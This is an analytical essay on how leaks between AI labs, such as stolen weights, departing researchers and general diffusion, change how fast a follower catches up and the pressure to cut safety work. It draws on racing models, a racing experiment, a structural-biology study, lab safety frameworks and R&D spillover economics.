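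T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, on the day the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research.

If the two had been moving at the same speed until then, the leader was also moving at a + δG, so the raw lead is G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. This ratio is greater than 1 whenever there is any diffusion. A follower that relies on copying takes longer than the raw lead to draw level because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. Anyone who knows both times can use their ratio to work out u, and then δ.

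Gan took both time estimates from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by a group of AI forecasters. They judged that the United States had a raw lead of about four to eight months over China, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

We can apply the middle of that range to the leader who is six months ahead and assume the follower would need 12 months to catch up. The ratio is 2, so u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. Diffusion then provides 80 percent of the follower's progress, and the follower's own research alone would move it at a fifth of the leader's pace. If the leader halted, the follower would close the first half of the gap in 3.8 months and the second half in another 8.2.

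### One leak or a lasting one

This example applies Gan's formula at constant speed and doesn't appear in the paper. Suppose the follower steals the weights of a model the leader finished three months ago. That halves the gap and cuts the raw lead from six months to three. But the catch-up time falls only from 12 months to 8.2, because the theft lets the follower skip the half of the gap it would have closed quickly anyway.

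The leader then recovers some of its lead, because with a narrower gap the follower has less to copy and moves at only 60 percent of the leader's pace. If the leader keeps going as before, it regains half of the lost gap in 5.2 months and half of the lost catch-up time in 4.3. A bigger theft closes more of the gap at first, but the leader still regains half of that loss in 5.2 months, since the recovery time depends only on δ.

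A lasting leak, by contrast, shrinks the lead gradually. Suppose δ doubles permanently, perhaps because an intruder gains lasting access to the leader's internal messaging system or because the leader's researchers start moving steadily to the follower. The raw lead is still six months on the first day, but over the next year it shrinks towards three months and the catch-up time falls towards six. The table gives both quantities in months, assuming the leader keeps its pace.

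| | First day | After 6 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leak that halves the gap: raw lead | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| One leak that halves the gap: catch-up time | 8.2 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Diffusion doubles for good: raw lead | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Diffusion doubles for good: catch-up time | 8.2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Both leaks initially shorten the follower's catch-up time by the same amount, but the second is harder to detect and does more harm in the long run. A leader comparing models would notice the first leak as soon as the follower started selling the stolen model, but would see no sign of the second until the follower's later models turned out better than expected.

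Doubling δ is a drastic change, because a leak would have to add as much knowledge as the follower already gets from papers, distillation and everything else combined. If diffusion rose by only a tenth, the catch-up time would fall by about 0.6 months at first and by 1.1 months in the end.

The researcher who changes jobs without taking any files fits neither row of the table. The hire can be represented as an increase in a, since the method makes the follower's own research more productive. If it made that research a quarter faster, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 10.7. The effect is fairly small because the follower's own research provides only a fifth of its progress, and it would be larger for a follower that copied less.

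Some leaks would combine these effects. A stolen model that is good at programming could help with the thief's own research, so the theft would both narrow the gap and raise *a*. The leader would then win back less than the table shows.

### Where the estimate is weakest

Nobody has measured δ. Gan inferred it from the two times suggested by the AI Futures Project, which called its proposals tentative and had spent less than a week on them. With a 12-month catch-up time, a raw lead of four months means that diffusion provides 94 percent of the follower's progress and δ is about 0.24. A raw lead of eight months means 58 percent and a δ of about 0.07. After a single leak, the leader would regain half of the lost gap in three months in the first case and nine and a half in the second. The forecasters' own range is therefore wide enough to change the recovery time threefold.

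Even a good measurement of δ wouldn't show how much leakage contributes to it, because δ also includes publication and distillation through ordinary paid access. A lab that stopped every theft and indiscreet conversation would reduce δ by an unknown amount.

The constant-speed formula also exaggerates some effects. In Gan's full model, compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research, so the follower gets faster while it is catching up. Halving diffusion then lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, compared with 16.3 under the constant-speed formula. The formula also cannot produce a catch-up time shorter than the raw lead, such as the four months considered at the start for a follower six months behind, but this can happen when compute is growing. In Gan's full model, a follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion makes up a six-month lead in 4.4 months.

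The calibration looks least realistic on compute. To fit a catch-up time of a year, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research amounts to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Parrack puts America's advantage in AI compute over China at about nine to one, which would give China 11 percent of America's compute, and an individual Chinese lab has more than a quarter of a leading American lab's compute if the 3.5-fold estimate is right. Parrack thinks an edge of that size would make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast. With that ratio and a six-month raw lead, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.1 months instead of 12. Either the forecasters' one-year estimate is too long, or Chinese labs get less out of their chips than Parrack assumes.

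The effect of a leak also lasts longer when the follower is stronger. With those figures, a leak that halved the gap would leave a catch-up time of 4.7 months, and the leader would need almost nine months to regain half of the lead it lost. Recovery is slow because a stronger follower depends less on copying, so a narrower gap slows the follower less. In the extreme case of two labs with equal compute that learn nothing from each other, a single leak would narrow the gap permanently unless one of them changed its pace. The leading American labs are closer to that case than the United States and China are, though those labs certainly learn from each other.

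Compute can't leak the way a method or a file of weights can. A follower can buy, rent or smuggle chips, but it can't get them by hiring a rival's employee. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China. A follower that catches up by theft therefore still has to do research and serve customers with its own chips, which is why the follower in the example falls behind again after a single theft.

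In Gan's formula, diffusion can bring a follower level with the leader but never past it, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. To overtake, its own research must advance faster than the leader does. In the example with a 12-month catch-up time, the leader could slow to a fifth of its pace and stay ahead, though its lead would shrink to almost nothing. Against the stronger follower, it could slow only to about half.

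## How labs respond when a rival draws closer

If a theft halves the gap between two labs, the leader has less time to spend on safety before the follower catches up. Whether the leader then cuts its safety work depends on how much it minds losing and what it expects the follower to do. The simplest model of this choice most clearly supports the idea that leaks increase the pressure to cut corners on safety, but in two later models a close race can be safer than an unequal one.

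### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

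A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays behind if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so

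s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

The model has no unit of time, but we can add one. As an illustration, suppose full precautions would slow a lab by 15 months, so that a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.4, and suppose enmity is 0.8.

| Lead | Δ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
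| 3 months | 0.2 | 25% | 75% |

If the leader is six months ahead and keeps its safety at 50 percent, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 10 percent to overtake, which is worth no more to it than losing. If a leak halves the lead and the leader stays at 50 percent, the runner-up could overtake at just under 30 percent, for a payoff of about 0.3 instead of 0.1. The leader can prevent this only by dropping to 25 percent itself. But a leader with a two-year lead could lose half of it and still take every precaution.

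Only the gap between first and second place matters in this model. A leak has no effect if it helps the top two teams equally, or if it helps a third team that remains third. The effect of a leak also depends on enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by letting teams promise part of the prize to good causes. If every team promised half, and valued those causes as much as keeping the money, effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The leader with a three-month lead could then return to 50 percent safety.

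The model probably exaggerates how sharply a leader would react. In it, the slightest edge in score wins the race outright, so two equally capable teams would take no precautions at all, which is hard to believe of real companies. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states competing for a dangerous military technology and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A leader in a less decisive race should therefore react less sharply.

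Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once. In the earlier example of a single theft, the leader regained half of its lost lead in about five months without changing its pace. A leader that expected this might keep its testing schedule and wait. It would have less reason to wait if its researchers kept leaving for the follower, because its lead would keep shrinking.

### When a leak adds a competitor

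A leak may also bring more labs into the race. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and find that adding teams makes a disaster more likely when capabilities are public. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. If μ is 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 75 percent with two teams and 87.5 percent with five.

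*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes a larger share of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

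Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a competitor caused. Such a firm may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

It is less clear that leakage creates competitors of this kind. The closest match is a group of researchers who leave a lab to found another, because the two labs then divide talent that was in one place. The match is imperfect because founders usually raise new money too, which increases the industry's total resources. Studies of noncompete laws have also found mixed results on whether letting people leave freely produces more start-ups.

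A leak can also turn a lab that was far behind into a serious competitor. A few leaked methods would rarely be enough, though, because so much of the best models' performance comes from compute. A company that catches up through distillation mainly threatens the leader's sales, because it is unlikely to reach the next milestone first if it depends on the leader's last model.

A method that saves computing power works much like extra resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources always bring AGI closer, but that their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. The leak of an efficient training method might therefore do less harm among three labs than among ten, even if it narrowed the gap equally in both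 cases.

In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab races harder as the number of labs rises, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, the labs may slow down as others join, because each has more to fear. In the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still rose.

### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft about rival states, found that the effect of closing the gap between rivals depends on how hostile they are. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each period. In any period, a state can wait or use the technology at any level up to its own.

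The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so using it is riskier than using the version one level below. At level 3 the technology carries no risk of disaster, so both states have a reason to wait. Each state's utility is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the states, as in Armstrong's model.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the laggard acts now, it has to use the most powerful version it can build and accept the full risk of disaster. If it catches up to level 2, it can use the level 1 version more safely. A laggard that badly wants to win may therefore take that risk while it is behind and become more careful once it has caught up.

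Whether it gambles depends on enmity multiplied by what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, roughly how likely the level 1 technology is to settle the race when a state uses it. They prove the following result for certain ranges of risk and of technological progress:

- If the product is high, the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie, because the laggard gambles.
- If it is moderate, the tie is more dangerous. The laggard holds back while it is behind, but both states use the cautious version once they are level.
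- If it is no more than twice the disaster risk of the cautious version, neither state uses the technology before it is safe.

A leak could therefore make a hostile laggard less inclined to cut corners by bringing it level with the leader. But a leak that closes only part of the gap could have the opposite effect. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to give up, and a leak that gives it a chance if it takes risks with safety brings it back into the race. So the most dangerous recipient may be a hostile rival that gains enough to compete but not enough to catch up.

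Stafford and colleagues briefly consider a world in which great powers can't keep secrets from one another. They expect equally capable hostile rivals to take fewer risks than unequal ones. But they also expect openness to make more laggards capable of competing, and a state with a temporary advantage to take greater risks to exploit it before losing it. They suspect extra competitors would make this worse, because a state can hope to reach the safe version first against one rival but not against many.

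These results describe the least risky equilibrium, in which the rivals coordinate on caution whenever caution is possible. They also assume that a laggard can win outright, which seems more plausible for a new weapon than for AI models that companies replace every few months. But this model does undermine the assumption that only the leader's recklessness matters. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up never builds anything dangerous because it always loses.

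Enmity is probably the hardest part of the model to judge for AI labs. It is low if a lab would lose only market share when a rival won, and high if the lab's leaders think the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Fear of another country's government could also make it high. If two Californian labs are only moderately hostile, the model predicts, as Armstrong's does, that narrowing the leader's lead adds to the danger. The two models' predictions may differ for an American lab and a Chinese one.

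*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason why a leader might not speed up. In the model, two firms can race, slow down or stop at any time, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk until the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and after that a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing without pause is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader close to the safety threshold may slow down or stop while its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

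In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm. Racing and pacing are both possible if the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. They set the hazard at 0.9 and gave one firm a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to race forever, it races immediately, because that earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival catches up. If the leader expects the rival to slow down once they are level, it does better by letting the rival catch up.

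A leak could have the opposite of its usual effect if it made the leader more willing to wait for its rival. A follower that is already close needs less time to catch up, so the leader gives up less by waiting. Waiting would help only if both firms thought the risk was substantial and each believed the other would stop racing once they were level. A leader whose work has just been stolen has little reason to believe this about the firm that stole it.

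### What players did when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom completed it. Each played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. It also scored more points immediately, earning 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent.

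The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The finding about falling behind came from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

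The finding that a lead makes players less likely to choose Unsafe is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis didn't account for the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a lead was estimated to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often overall.

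If a one-step gap closed after both players had chosen Safe, the laggard's odds of choosing Unsafe would fall by about 26 percent and the leader's would rise by about 34 percent. Taken at face value, this supports the idea that a leak makes the laggard less likely to cut corners and the leader more likely to. But the method practically guarantees that the two effects are equally strong (a 34 percent rise reverses a 26 percent fall), because it assumes that each step matters equally whether a player is ahead or behind. The experiment therefore can't show which reaction is stronger.

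Players responded much more reliably to what their opponent had just done. If a player had last chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by 84 to 90 percent, depending on the version of the analysis. If labs behave similarly, a leak that makes one lab more or less reckless could push the other in the same direction.

In the experiment, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose anyway risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. A trailing AI lab that causes a catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else, so the experiment gave trailing players more reason to be reckless than trailing labs have. The gaps between players also came from their own choices rather than from a sudden leak, so the analysis can't establish that falling behind caused the Unsafe choices.

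### Rushed work in structural biology

Better evidence that competition leads people to rush comes from scientists doing their normal work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank. The database records when teams worked on the same protein at the same time and includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

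Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Compared with teams working on proteins at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, teams working on those at the 90th were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race with another team. They finished more than two months sooner, and their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

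Promising proteins may be harder to work on, but that doesn't seem to explain all of the lower quality. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover a wide variety of proteins, and who care less about publishing first. Only about a fifth of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of everyone else's. The link between a protein's promise and lower quality was weaker in these groups. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers also said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

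Losing a race to publish hurts scientists less than they fear. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal, but the winners got far from all the credit. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists tend to think being scooped is catastrophic when it probably isn't. AI labs might likewise cut safety work to defend a lead that is worth less than they think.

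The study is more informative about the number of competitors than about the distance between them. Structural biologists usually can't see how far along their rivals are, so they rush because someone might be ahead, not because a known lead has shrunk. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the worry that leaks create competitors than for Armstrong's formula.

Quality also differs from safety in how easily mistakes can be repaired. Later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. After a dangerous model has escaped or helped someone build a weapon, a lab can't count on repairing the harm by redoing a safety test.

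### What AI companies have done

AI companies have sped up when a rival drew closer. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Two years earlier, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, *The New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up the reviews meant to check that the products were fair and ethical. ChatGPT was built on the transformer, which Google had developed and published, so Google's knowledge had helped to create the competitor without a leak.

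Some public evidence also suggests that testing times have shrunk. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on GPT-4o, and that automation had since made its testing more efficient.

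Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter tests, but these reports can't separate it from other possible causes. Companies now release models much more often, and a small update to a tested model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. The reports cover only a few models from one company, and they rely largely on people who were unhappy with the process. None of them links a shorter test to a leak. Showing such a link would require knowing when a lab learned that its lead had shrunk and whether it changed a planned test afterwards.

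Some companies' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser, stating that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

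Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a comparable clause in a footnote. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A leak would affect these clauses differently. OpenAI's applies only when a rival releases a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, so a poached researcher wouldn't trigger it unless the rival went on to release such a system. Stolen weights might trigger it almost at once, because a thief could run the model without any of the original safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its position in the race. If a leak let a rival overtake Anthropic, the promise would no longer apply, even if the models were as dangerous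 as before.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since a careful lab may reduce the total risk very little by holding back once a reckless rival has released an equally dangerous system. But a promise with exceptions also reassures competitors less. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. They have less reason to do so if the commitment could lapse as soon as they catch up.

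Gan is less optimistic about promises by a single lab. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, and their response depends on how the prize is divided. Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the incentive to hurry either. In Gan's baseline example, making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent. A common limit on the compute labs put into capability research lowers it to about 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties.

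## When leakage weakens the reason to race

A lab that has agreed to safety controls still gains by getting ahead of its rivals. Leakage can shrink that gain, because a discovery is worth less to a lab if its rivals will soon have it too.

### Two firms that learn from each other

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built a simple model of this effect. Two firms sell the same product, and each can do research to make it more cheaply. An amount x of research lowers a firm's own cost per unit by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the share of the research that reaches the rival. Research gets harder the more a firm does, so x costs γx²/2. The firms then choose how much to produce, and the price is a − bQ, where Q is their combined output.

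If both firms' costs start at A, firm i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

A firm's own research, x_i, raises its output by less when β is high, because the rival's costs fall too and the rival competes harder. The rival's research, x_j, hurts the firm if β is below 0.5 and helps it if β is above 0.5. When each firm chooses the research that maximises its own profit, both end up at

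x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Each firm's costs then fall by (1 + β)x, with x coming from its own research and βx from its rival's. The table gives the results for b = 1, γ = 2 and a − A = 1. It also shows how much research each firm would do if the two chose their research levels jointly but still competed for customers.

| Share that leaks (β) | Research per firm | Cost of that research | Total cost reduction per firm | Research per firm if set jointly |
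|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

When everything leaks, each firm does half as much research as when nothing leaks and spends a quarter as much on it. Costs still fall just as far, because each firm gets the other's research for free. They fall furthest when half of the research leaks, whatever the values of b and γ. If we read falling costs as growing AI capability, leakage could lead every lab to do less research while the technology advances faster.

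With no leakage, competing firms do more than twice as much research as they would if they decided jointly, because each hopes to take sales from the other. This excess disappears at β = 0.5, so partial leakage is enough to remove the competitive part of the incentive. But the model includes no risk of catastrophe, so even firms acting together have no safety reason to slow down, and at high β they would speed up.

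How much knowledge leaks depends partly on the kind of work. In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that β is higher for general research than for applied development, and higher for standardised products than for distinctive products. Frontier labs sell fairly similar models, so β may be high for their broad ideas and lower for the engineering that makes a particular model work.

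The model adds the two firms' research together as if they never discovered the same thing. AI labs often make the same discoveries, and a leak then saves the rival less work, so total progress might fall.

It also assumes that both firms leak equally, but a theft may help only one side. Suppose half of firm 1's research reaches firm 2 and nothing comes back. When the equations are reworked with the same numbers, firm 1's research falls from 0.29 to 0.13 and firm 2's rises from 0.29 to 0.40. Firm 2 now sells more, so it gains more from each further cut in its costs. A one-way leak can therefore discourage research at the lab that loses the knowledge and encourage it at the lab that receives it.

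### What companies did when rivals used their research

Companies do plenty of research even though much of the benefit goes to others. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used changes in American tax incentives to estimate how one firm's research affects other firms. A firm can learn from others working on similar technology, but it loses business when a direct competitor's research succeeds. The paper found that the gains from learning outweighed the lost business, and that research was on average worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

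That average may be too optimistic for frontier labs. Many firms share a technology but not customers, as a chipmaker and a car company might, so they can learn from each other with little loss of sales. The leading AI labs share both, so a leak between them is more likely to reduce the originator's sales. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research did less for others because those firms worked more in technological niches, but frontier labs hardly fit that description.

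Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, used 800,000 scientific papers by American companies to study whether firms cut back on research when rivals use their work. The sample in a 2020 version of the study was 3,807 listed manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. The researchers counted a company's science as useful to the company if its own patents cited its papers, and as having spilled over if a competitor's patents cited them.

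Companies produced more papers when they used their own science and fewer when rivals used it. A doubling of citations by rivals was associated with about 5 percent fewer papers. This may understate the effect, because in a booming field a company publishes more and its rivals also cite it more. To avoid this problem, Arora and colleagues looked at increases in rivals' patenting that came from research tax credits, and found a larger drop of about 10 percent. They don't claim to have established cause and effect. Still, companies' stock market values also fell when rivals used their science, which fits the idea that spillovers made the research less profitable.

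Fewer papers could also mean that companies kept more results secret rather than that they did less research. But the noncompete finding, which measures spending rather than papers, supports the explanation that they did less research. Listed companies spent about a tenth more on research when their staff were less free to leave.

Companies took years to respond to rivals' citations of their research. Arora and colleagues found that citations from four or five years earlier made the most difference to how much a company published, while those from the previous year made no clear difference. An AI lab would train several generations of models in four or five years, although it may also react faster than a manufacturer did in 1990.

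Companies may also respond to leakage by changing what they work on. Research, as opposed to product development, fell from over 31 percent of American corporate research and development in 1985 to about 20 percent in 2008. Growing spillovers are one possible reason. In a well-known case, Apple, Microsoft and 3Com benefited from discoveries at Xerox's Palo Alto lab, but the laser printer was close enough to Xerox's own business to repay the company's investment in the lab, at least for a time.

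Development itself showed no such decline. Firms filed more patents when their rivals had filed more, perhaps because a rival's progress spurred them on or because both saw the same opportunities. If AI labs behave in the same way, leakage will make them less willing to fund open-ended research and more eager to turn known methods into products. They would compete less to find new ideas but just as hard to release the next model, and labs are most tempted to shorten their safety tests when they are racing to release a model.

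### Why publishing everything would end Gan's race

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research takes a fixed 5 percent of compute, so a lab that moves more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

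Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month is how much H falls if the labs take one month longer. If it is 1 percent, another month lowers H by 0.01. A lab slows down until the value of a month has fallen to its hurdle, which is the smallest reduction in hazard for which it will accept another month of delay. For a racing lab,

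hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at a half. The three parts of the hurdle are then:

- **Impatience**, r, which adds 0.25 percent a month because a lab would rather have its payoff sooner.
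- **The hazard externality**, (N − 1)r, which adds 0.50 percent. If one lab slows down alone, the danger from the other two remains, so the total hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three slowed.
- **The contest**, κ(N − 1)π, which adds 7.5 percent because arriving sooner takes winning chances away from rivals.

A racing lab will therefore wait another month only if that month is worth at least about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent, because no lab gains on another and the rule is set to account for all of the danger. The next table shows the calibrated outcomes, including those if a head start matters half or twice as much as Gan assumes.

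| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If all three labs published every capability finding immediately, the outcome would match the common rule. The labs would share one frontier, so research couldn't put any of them ahead, and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because one lab's research would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as research by all three, and would raise the shared hazard in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh the benefit of speed against the danger as the common rule does.

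These outcomes follow from scenario inputs and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so the model isn't evidence that the contest between real labs is strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, ending only the contest closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 91 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest.

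Slowing down also helps only if safety research advances in the extra time. In the model, if safety knowledge didn't grow, an extra month would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

It's also hard to believe that labs would cut capability research to a fraction of a percent of their compute. The labs in Gan's model care only about what they have at the end of the period, whereas a real lab needs better models to keep its customers in the meantime. Leaks can make the final prize less valuable without reducing what a lab earns from its next release. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* often took the immediate points for choosing Unsafe, even when the risk of a setback was highest.

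### Why openness might tighten the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, was much less hopeful about openness. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he considered what would happen if developers released their code and published their ideas as soon as they could. Everyone would have the same algorithms, so developers would differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them would be near the frontier in the final stages of the race to superintelligent AI.

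A close race could make it impossible to pause. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test, and developers can only start on it once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can take those six months and stay ahead, but one with several rivals a few weeks behind would probably lose first place to somebody less careful. A close race also makes it harder to adopt any safety measure that makes a model worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a big lead can use it without falling behind. And the more developers are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

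Bostrom and Gan agree that openness would bring the labs level, but they disagree about whether one lab could still finish first. Gan assumes that labs share even the last step, so they all finish together and none gains by rushing. In Bostrom's scenario, a lab can still finish first by skipping the six months of safety work, even if every lab has read the same papers. Gan's assumption is harder to meet, because a lab might publish its methods for years and still keep its final training run to itself. It has the most reason to do so when the prize for finishing first is large.

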